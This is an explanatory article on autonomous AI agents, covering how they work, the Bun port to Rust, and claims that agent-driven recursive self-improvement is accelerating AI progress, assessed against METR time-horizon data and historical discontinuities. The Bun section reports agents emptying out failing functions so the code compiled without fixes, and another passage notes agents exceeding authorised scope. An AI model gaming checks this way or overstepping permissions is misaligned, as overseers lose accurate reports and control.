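# Autonomous AI agents and the claim that they bring a non-linear acceleration of AI development

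## What an autonomous AI agent is and how it works

An autonomous AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that takes a goal from a person and works towards it by itself. It uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and considers the result of each step before choosing the next. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent may work for hours or days. Since 2024, AI companies have given agents a growing share of the programming and experimentation involved in making new AI systems. Some researchers and company heads believe this has made AI progress non-linear, meaning that its pace is now increasing. Whether they are right depends first on what agents can do without human help.

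### The model underneath

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers after each error. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely.

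Training compute is the total calculation used to make a model. Inference compute is the calculation used to run it, and an agent working for a week uses far more of it than a chatbot answering one question. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

### The loop

A language model can write a command but needs other software to run it on a computer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there. Engineers call the software around the model the scaffold, or sometimes the harness.

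Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a program crashes on certain files and to fix it. The scaffold puts the request into the model's context (its input text), along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model writes a short plan to reproduce the crash, find the faulty line, change it and run the tests. It then writes a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that the scaffold recognises as a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the context. The model continues from this longer context, so if the crash did not occur, it may revise the plan, for example by trying a larger file. The context grows with every round until the model issues a command to finish or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or tokens and ends the run.

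*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its familiar form. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the record of everything it has observed (*o*) and done (*a*) so far. It picks its next action with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). *ReAct* enlarged the set of permitted actions from *A*, the commands that affect the outside world, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing outside and brings back no observation. It is added to the context, so a plan or a note on progress can shape later actions.

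The first agents of this kind were modest. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, three commands for using Wikipedia: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require two or more articles, the agent answered 27.4% correctly. The same model did slightly worse when it acted without thoughts (25.7%) and slightly better when it reasoned without looking anything up (29.4%). A system that could fall back from the agent to pure reasoning, or the reverse, reached 35.1%. In a hand-labelled sample of failures, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of those from pure reasoning and none of the agent's. The agent's most common failure was faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. The researchers stopped runs after seven steps, or five on a fact-checking benchmark,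 because they found that more steps did not help.

A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), traced the method's success in a text-based household game to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. It found that interleaving thoughts with actions contributed little, and that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, disrupted the results. If that is right, the ability to plan has to come from training, and a loop only lets a model use it.

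### Training for long runs

Long runs are difficult because mistakes accumulate. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right and the agent never repairs an error, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps almost never does. At 99.9% per step, the success rates are about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. An agent therefore needs very reliable steps or the ability to notice and undo mistakes, and in practice some of both.

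Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers. Before this training, the loop had been the worst of four methods for those models, and afterwards it was the best. Reinforcement learning takes the idea of training on successful runs much further. It is best suited to tasks whose results a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known one. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can run them in very large numbers. Because the score covers the whole run, training can also favour sequences in which the model made a mistake, noticed it, and recovered.

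According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*, the Chinese company's team credits the model's ability to sustain long tasks to a large expansion of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which it practises. These came to include workflows lasting several days, nested folders in place of single files, and a variety of scaffolds. The team's internal index across more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725, peaking at around 4,000 environments and then dipping slightly.

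### Scaffolds, memory and sub-agents

The scaffold affects how well a model performs, so an agent's test score reflects both the model and its scaffold. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do, chooses among several scaffolds when it examines a new model and adjusts the chosen one to remove spurious failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each run continues over many steps, up to a limit on tokens and time.

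One of the scaffold's jobs is to make up for the model's limited memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has a window of up to a million tokens, but a large project can require far more. A port of the software toolkit Bun, described below, used 5.9 billion fresh input tokens, enough to fill that window 5,900 times. Agents get around this limit by keeping plans, rules and lists of unfinished work in files, which a model that starts with an empty context can read before carrying on. In its guide to moving large bodies of code between languages, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, recommends a work queue that a script rebuilds from disk every time. A piece of work counts as done when its output file exists, so an interrupted job can resume where it stopped.

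Files also let agents share work. A lead agent or a script can split a job among sub-agents, which work in parallel, each with its own context, and report back. Separate contexts also help with checking code. A model that has just written code still has its own reasoning in its context and tends to approve the result. A sub-agent that receives only the changed lines and is told to assume they are wrong finds more faults.

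### Degrees of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role the user still plays.

| Level | Role of the user | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything; the agent helps on request |
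| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, pause the run, ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Allow or refuse consequential steps, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the log, press an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale for rating risk, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The version by Feng and colleagues is distinctive because they claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

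Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the account of Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as models become more generally capable. Feng and colleagues partly concede this in the test they propose. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add human help one level at a time until the agent passed a set threshold. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. On that test, a weak agent cannot reach level 5 on a hard task, whatever its designers intended, though a developer can always restrict a strong agent to a lower level.

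"Self-governed" here means only that the agent chooses its own steps within limits set by people. Those limits are the goal, the permissions (which files, websites and accounts the agent may touch) and the budget of time or money. The definition does not require the agent to have purposes of its own. In 2026, agents sometimes exceeded the scope that people had authorised.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction, occasionally more than a hundred. A model classified the decisions, so some classifications may be wrong. The study also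 covered only sessions with a person in the conversation. Anthropic says the sessions it excluded make up a substantial share of total use, and they probably include the most autonomous work.

### Deployment from 2024 to 2026

The first agents to become widely known were those that operate a computer through its screen, much as a person does. Anthropic published its work on a model of this kind in 2024. OpenAI had released Operator by mid-2025, when Feng and colleagues placed it at level 2. By then, the start-up Cognition also had Devin, a software engineering agent, and Google had Deep Research, which gathers sources and writes a report.

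Programming became the main use of agents. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showing signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%.

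At the start of 2026, agents still worked unsupervised only for short stretches. The longest in a February study by Anthropic lasted more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported from the same study that new users let the agent proceed without their approval in only about a fifth of sessions. Anthropic interpreted the results to mean that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

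Within months, companies were describing much longer runs. In May 2026, Alibaba said that its Qwen3.7-Max model could keep working on a complex task for up to 35 hours. TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026) describes an internal test in which the model made more than 1,000 tool calls to speed up one piece of low-level code. In a documented case from the same month, a fleet of dozens of agents worked on one project. However, *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026) describes most agents as less than fully autonomous.

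### A fleet at work: the port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running, building and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written it in Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory errors kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how Bun's founder, Sumner, moved all 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, to Rust in 11 days, between 3 and 14 May. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is an interested party, though his account is unusually detailed.

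Sumner did most of the preparation himself. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and the model wrote the conclusions into a guide. A second file recorded how long each piece of data in the program had to stay in memory. He read both files, then tried the procedure on three source files before running it on all 1,448.

About 50 workflows did the rest of the work. Usually, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it would fail, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once in four separate copies of the project and produced about 1,300 lines a minute. None of that code worked at first. Compiling it produced some 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from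 972 to 23, and on 14 May the test suite passed on all six platforms.

Sumner supervised the agents as they worked. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work, so he had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when instructed to make every part compile, agents emptied out functions that contained errors, which made the code compile without fixing the functions. He then gave the reviewers a stricter rule. Throughout, he corrected the process that generated the code and left the code itself to the agents. This comes closest to level 3 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, because the agents led the work while a person watched, interrupted and redirected them.

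At Anthropic's public prices, the run would have cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, though nobody tested this, and he says the team would never have attempted the job by hand. After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions, things that had worked before but no longer did. The team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust omits from the released version of a program. The new version also fixed 128 bugs and ran 2–5% faster, and Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June.

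The port is good evidence that a fleet of agents can finish a very large piece of engineering, but the task was close to ideal. Anthropic's guide lists the reasons: the work splits into thousands of separate files, the old program serves as an exact specification, and a test suite checks the result. Bun's suite makes over a million individual checks, and it could test both versions in the same way because it was written in a third language. Much research has nothing comparable, since there is no earlier program to show what the right answer is.

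### Alibaba's sixteen days

In August 2026, Alibaba claimed a longer run with less supervision. It announced that Qwen3.8-Max had worked for 16 days on a software project without human intervention (Alibaba, 2026). The product was oh-my-cli, a command-line tool that serves as a framework for other agents. According to The Decoder, the model took in user requests, turned them into a list of tasks, wrote and tested the code, and repeated the process. By 30 July it had made 265 commits (saved sets of changes), "all without a single human touch".

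The claim rests on Alibaba's own testing, and no outside group had repeated the run when the press reported it. Alibaba has released the tool's code, so anyone can judge the product, but a finished product is weak evidence that nobody intervened during the run. The agents on Bun made 6,502 commits in 11 days, about 590 a day, while Qwen3.8-Max made 17 a day. Commits vary too much in size for a strict comparison, but the gap is wide enough to show that running time is a poor measure of work done. Running time also differs from METR's time horizon, which rates a task by how long it would take a skilled person.

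## What "non-linear acceleration" can mean, and who claims it

Agents that can port half a million lines of code can also do part of the work of making the next AI model, and the heads of several companies say that this has changed the pace of progress. The phrase "non-linear acceleration" is ambiguous. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year. Exponential growth is therefore non-linear, even though its doubling time is constant. Someone who calls AI progress non-linear may mean only that it is continuing at the same exponential rate, or may mean that the doubling time has shortened.

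### Four patterns on one index

Suppose an index of AI capability has risen by 15 points a year for several years. It may continue at that rate. It may have a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate, or a jump, which is a one-off gain followed by a return to the old rate. Or the rate may keep rising year after year.

If every 15 points represents a doubling in the length of task that agents can complete, an unchanged slope of 15 points a year is exponential growth with a doubling time of one year. A trend break to 30 points a year cuts the doubling time to six months, where it stays. A slope that keeps rising keeps shortening the doubling time, which is superexponential growth.

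| Pattern | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Task length after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged slope | +15 | +30 | +45 | 8 times the start |
| Trend break: the slope doubles at the end of year 1 | +15 | +45 | +75 | 32 times |
| Jump: 15 extra points during year 2 | +15 | +45 | +60 | 16 times |
| Superexponential: the rate doubles every year from the start | about +22 | about +65 | about +152 | about 1,100 times |

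After two years the trend break and the jump are both at +45, and they cannot be told apart from the index alone until the third year. The superexponential path pulls ahead early here because its rate starts climbing immediately. If the rate began its yearly doubling only at the end of year 1, the index would be at about +37 after two years and +80 after three, not far from the trend break's +45 and +75.

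Recent changes are even harder to interpret. Three months after its slope doubles, the index is less than four points above its old path, and a single jump worth three months of progress would put it at the same level. Developers also release models at irregular intervals, and the gains vary in size, so a few months of fast progress are weak evidence of a lasting change.

### How a change of scale makes or hides a bend

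The same data can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Suppose a model passes or fails each question on a test, and the ratio of passes to failures multiplies by seven every year. If the ratio starts at one pass for every 49 failures, the raw score goes from 2% to 12.5%, then 50%, 87.5% and 98%. Progress on the raw score seems to take off in the second year and stall in the fourth, but the logarithm of the ratio rises in a straight line.

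Long agent runs have a similar effect because errors accumulate over the steps. Even if the error rate per step falls steadily, a count of completed thousand-step runs will stay near zero for a while and then rise suddenly.

A logarithmic scale suits this question because it gives every doubling the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and a bend means that the doubling time has changed. The choice of measure also matters. Moving from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may take less additional skill than moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. If so, steadily growing skill would produce ever shorter doubling times in task length, and the graph would show superexponential growth even though skill had not sped up. A claim of acceleration therefore means little unless the person making it specifies the measure, the scale, and the old and new rates.

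### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for jumps in the history of technology, which it calls discontinuities. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect by extrapolating the past. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as people across most intellectual work.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress.

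AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) gives a worked example. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the record had been rising by two units a year. A new device reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the device is a 95-year discontinuity. The 15-point jump in the table above would count as a one-year discontinuity.

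The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and the strength of explosives. It found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Many came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear, and only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one jump of that kind. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper bound. A more useful base rate is their estimate that a trend had, on average, about one large, clear jump per thousand years.

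Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. Yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The two AI trends in the collection are much less dramatic. AlexNet, a neural network that cut errors in image recognition in 2012, was not a ten-year jump, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. The best chess program did not make a ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018 either.

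The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier points. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship size had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. A superexponential curve can fit the past well and still predict the next decade badly. The hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

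This record counts strongly against expecting AI agents to cause a jump of ten years or more, which on the example index would be 150 points from a single advance. It is much weaker evidence about a doubled slope, which might never register as a discontinuity. AI Impacts recorded several lasting changes of rate. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace remarks that a change in the growth rate is often the more basic event, with the discontinuity as its beginning. The low base rate for jumps therefore can't be used as a base rate for trend breaks, which are what most people now claim for AI.

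### The case for a sudden change

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

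The weak step in Good's argument is the one from "better" machines to an "explosion". If each generation's improvement were half the size of the previous one, improvement would continue forever, but the total gain would never reach twice the first gain. The time between generations matters too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took up Good's argument, recast it as a question about growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further intelligence a gain in intelligence can produce. He treated that question as open. The outcome depends on whether each gain outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

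AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything. It said it would take the argument much more seriously if quantitative models of the actual loop pointed to very fast growth, or if there were a strong reason to expect this loop to be exceptional. It also noted that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one from outside. In the terms used here, Good's explosion is superexponential growth.

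Another argument for a jump is that intelligence may rest on a single simple insight, so whoever finds it would gain everything at once. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused discontinuities. A further argument is that a developer with one human-level system can run huge numbers of copies. The reply is that this is true of any software, and a new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on just as many machines. On this view, copying can only amplify a jump that something else started. This is a good reply in the case of AI agents, because each model since 2024 has replaced a predecessor that was already in wide use.

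The argument from thresholds is harder to dismiss. Smooth progress in boat-building can suddenly put the next island within reach, and smooth progress in AI might suddenly make some valuable task possible. AI Impacts countered that when people can see a large prize beyond a threshold, they spend more to reach it, so value for money should change gradually even when a technical measure leaps. The group acknowledged that it had little evidence for this theory. One clear threshold case in its own historical research is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been gaining speed for years but could not make the crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. She also says that someone watching the trend in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted the sudden arrival of intercontinental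 missiles. Thresholds can thus produce real jumps in what a technology is useful for, and the smoother trends underneath may give warning of them.

### Orban's "jolts"

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, tried to make the idea of ever-faster progress measurable. If *C* is capability at a given time, its first derivative *C*′ is the speed of improvement, its second derivative *C*″ is the acceleration, and its third derivative *C*‴ is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban calls this third derivative the jolt and hypothesizes that AI has a sustained positive jolt. To compare technologies, he divides the jolt by the current level of capability, *J* = *C*‴ / *C*. He expects shortages of chips, energy or money to damp the jolt, so he multiplies *J* by the unused share of the scarcest resource.

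The definition is much weaker than Orban's term for it, "superexponential", implies. Every steady exponential has a positive third derivative. So does the curve *C* = *t*³, even though its doubling time gets longer: it runs 1, 8, 27, 64, multiplying by 8, then by about 3.4, then by about 2.4. Orban concedes that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. He offers a second measure, *C*‴*C* / (*C*′*C*″), that separates the cases better. It equals exactly 1 for a steady exponential and one third for the cube curve, so a value well above 1 would suggest something more than steady exponential growth.

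Orban tested a detection program on artificial series, not real AI data. He generated series that followed exponential, levelling-off and jolting paths, added noise, and checked whether the program could pick out the jolting ones. With little noise, it caught 95% of them and raised a false alarm on 5% of the others. With heavy noise, those figures were 85% and 15%. Even in a simulation, that is a serious error rate for a rare event. If one real trend in ten were jolting and the data were noisy, about six alarms in ten would be false.

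Orban leaves the test on real benchmarks to future work and says that suitable long-run data do not yet exist. His simulations support the conclusion that a program can recognise a jolt in data built to contain one, but they provide no evidence that AI progress has a jolt.

### What company heads claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the strongest public claim. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a "lightning pace", with models going in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That pace is compatible with a steady exponential. By September 2026, his claim had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "AI has been advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. He called this recursive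 self-improvement (RSI), meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones.

This is a claim of a trend break with a date and a cause, but it includes neither an old rate nor a new one. In the same month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the "exponential" rate of development a warning sign. Taken literally, an exponential rate is what the industry had before the summer. His position is clearer from his proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", so he evidently thinks that only a partial form has arrived.

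In October 2026, around the public release of Google's flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported. He also said that researchers and the model now "work hand in hand" on the next version. This describes a way of working and implies no particular speed.

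Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was more guarded. In the interview *Sundar Pichai* (Kantrowitz), he reported "a steep point of inflection" inside the company after its developers received Argon, which could handle problems that earlier models could not. He also said that Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" and described agents that help human researchers with parts of model development. The inflection he reported is in what developers can do with the tool, which may or may not lead to faster gains in the models themselves.

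Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, according to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. Six months at the higher rate would put the index less than two months ahead of its old path, so there had been little time for a break in the trend to become visible. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

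By the end of November, Google's account had changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He was speaking of several newer models as well as Argon, so both explanations may be right. Still, an executive's interview is weaker evidence than a measured slope with a significance test.

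### Commercial interests

All of these people have money at stake, and their financial incentives are mixed. A company that says its models are improving themselves gives investors a reason to pay for its lead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share offering when Amodei called for a slower pace. It also noted that Elon Musk, who endorsed the call, runs xAI, which had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development. By the time of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic's shares were trading publicly. They rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

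Critics have also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies they govern, and Amodei mentions the charge himself. But his proposals have also slowed Anthropic's own work. The company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh, though, that wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

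Google has reasons to talk up progress. *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes Brin urging hundreds of employees in April to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to leave computing power for frontier models. A belief that the best current model helps to build the next one would justify both decisions.

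But Google also has reasons to sound calm. In September, US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, and a company that called its own models self-improving would invite such a law. Pichai's caution still carries some weight, because he can see DeepMind's unpublished research. Google is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* notes, so it stands to gain if Amodei's account of the pace proves right.

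## How long a task agents can complete, and how fast that length grows

Showing that AI development is accelerating requires a measure of progress, its old rate of growth and its new one. METR's time horizon can supply all three, and much of the public argument about the pace of AI refers to it. The time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

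Task length has no upper limit, so one scale can cover models of very different ability. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while the leading agents of 2026 have horizons of many hours. On an ordinary benchmark, GPT-2 would score close to zero and a recent model close to 100%, so their scores would show little about how far apart their abilities are.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

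Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and used software to score every attempt. In a three-second task, the agent identifies which of four files is the script from their names. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it rewrites part of a program for testing trading strategies to make it 30 times faster.

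The researchers then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated them.

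Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a pass or a failure. Agents pass fewer tasks as the human time grows, and the decline is fairly regular when the times are on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to each agent's results:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

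Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%. The fit uses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's passes and failures.

Suppose the fit gives an agent a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length counts as one step. The curve then predicts these success rates:

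| Human time for the task | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

The same agent has an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes. Estimating either horizon accurately requires both tasks that the agent passes and tasks that it fails. Once an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than the tasks in the test and has to be extrapolated.

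An agent with an overall success rate of 50% can still pass or fail individual tasks consistently. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts work as one long task only if it is coherent and nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. The port of Bun is not evidence that agents have a time horizon of years, because they could translate its files in parallel.

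### The series from 2023 to 2026

In January 2026, METR released a second version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version. The first six rows below come from that release. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. According to its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's chart in April. That value and the one for Claude Mythos Preview already include the correction.

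| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | Not included |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | Not included |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | Not included |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | Not included |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | Not included |
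| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | Not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | Included |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range | Included |

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. On 20 November, it published results from a harder test in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,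 and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, as Faisal cites the news site The Information.

### Three doubling times

The estimated growth rate depends on the release date of the earliest models in the fit. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days over models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. All three figures precede the March correction, but a 20% cut in the horizon is only about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by roughly a week.

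A 60-minute horizon grows to about 3.4 hours after a year if it doubles every 207 days, 6.9 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 hours if it doubles every 89 days. After two years, the slowest rate gives about 12 hours and the fastest about 290 hours, which is more than seven working weeks.

METR estimated the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days with both its old and new sets of tasks. It did not retest the oldest models on the new tasks, so it combined their old values with the new ones. The straight line fit the combined series slightly less well than it fit the original. A change in slope partway through would have this effect, but so small a difference could have other causes.

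### Did the slope change in 2024?

Kwa and colleagues already suspected a change in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and models released in 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days on their own. Using the same method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, the researchers found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. That figure is probably too short, because the benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code. They may understate how long an outsider needs for the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the growth.

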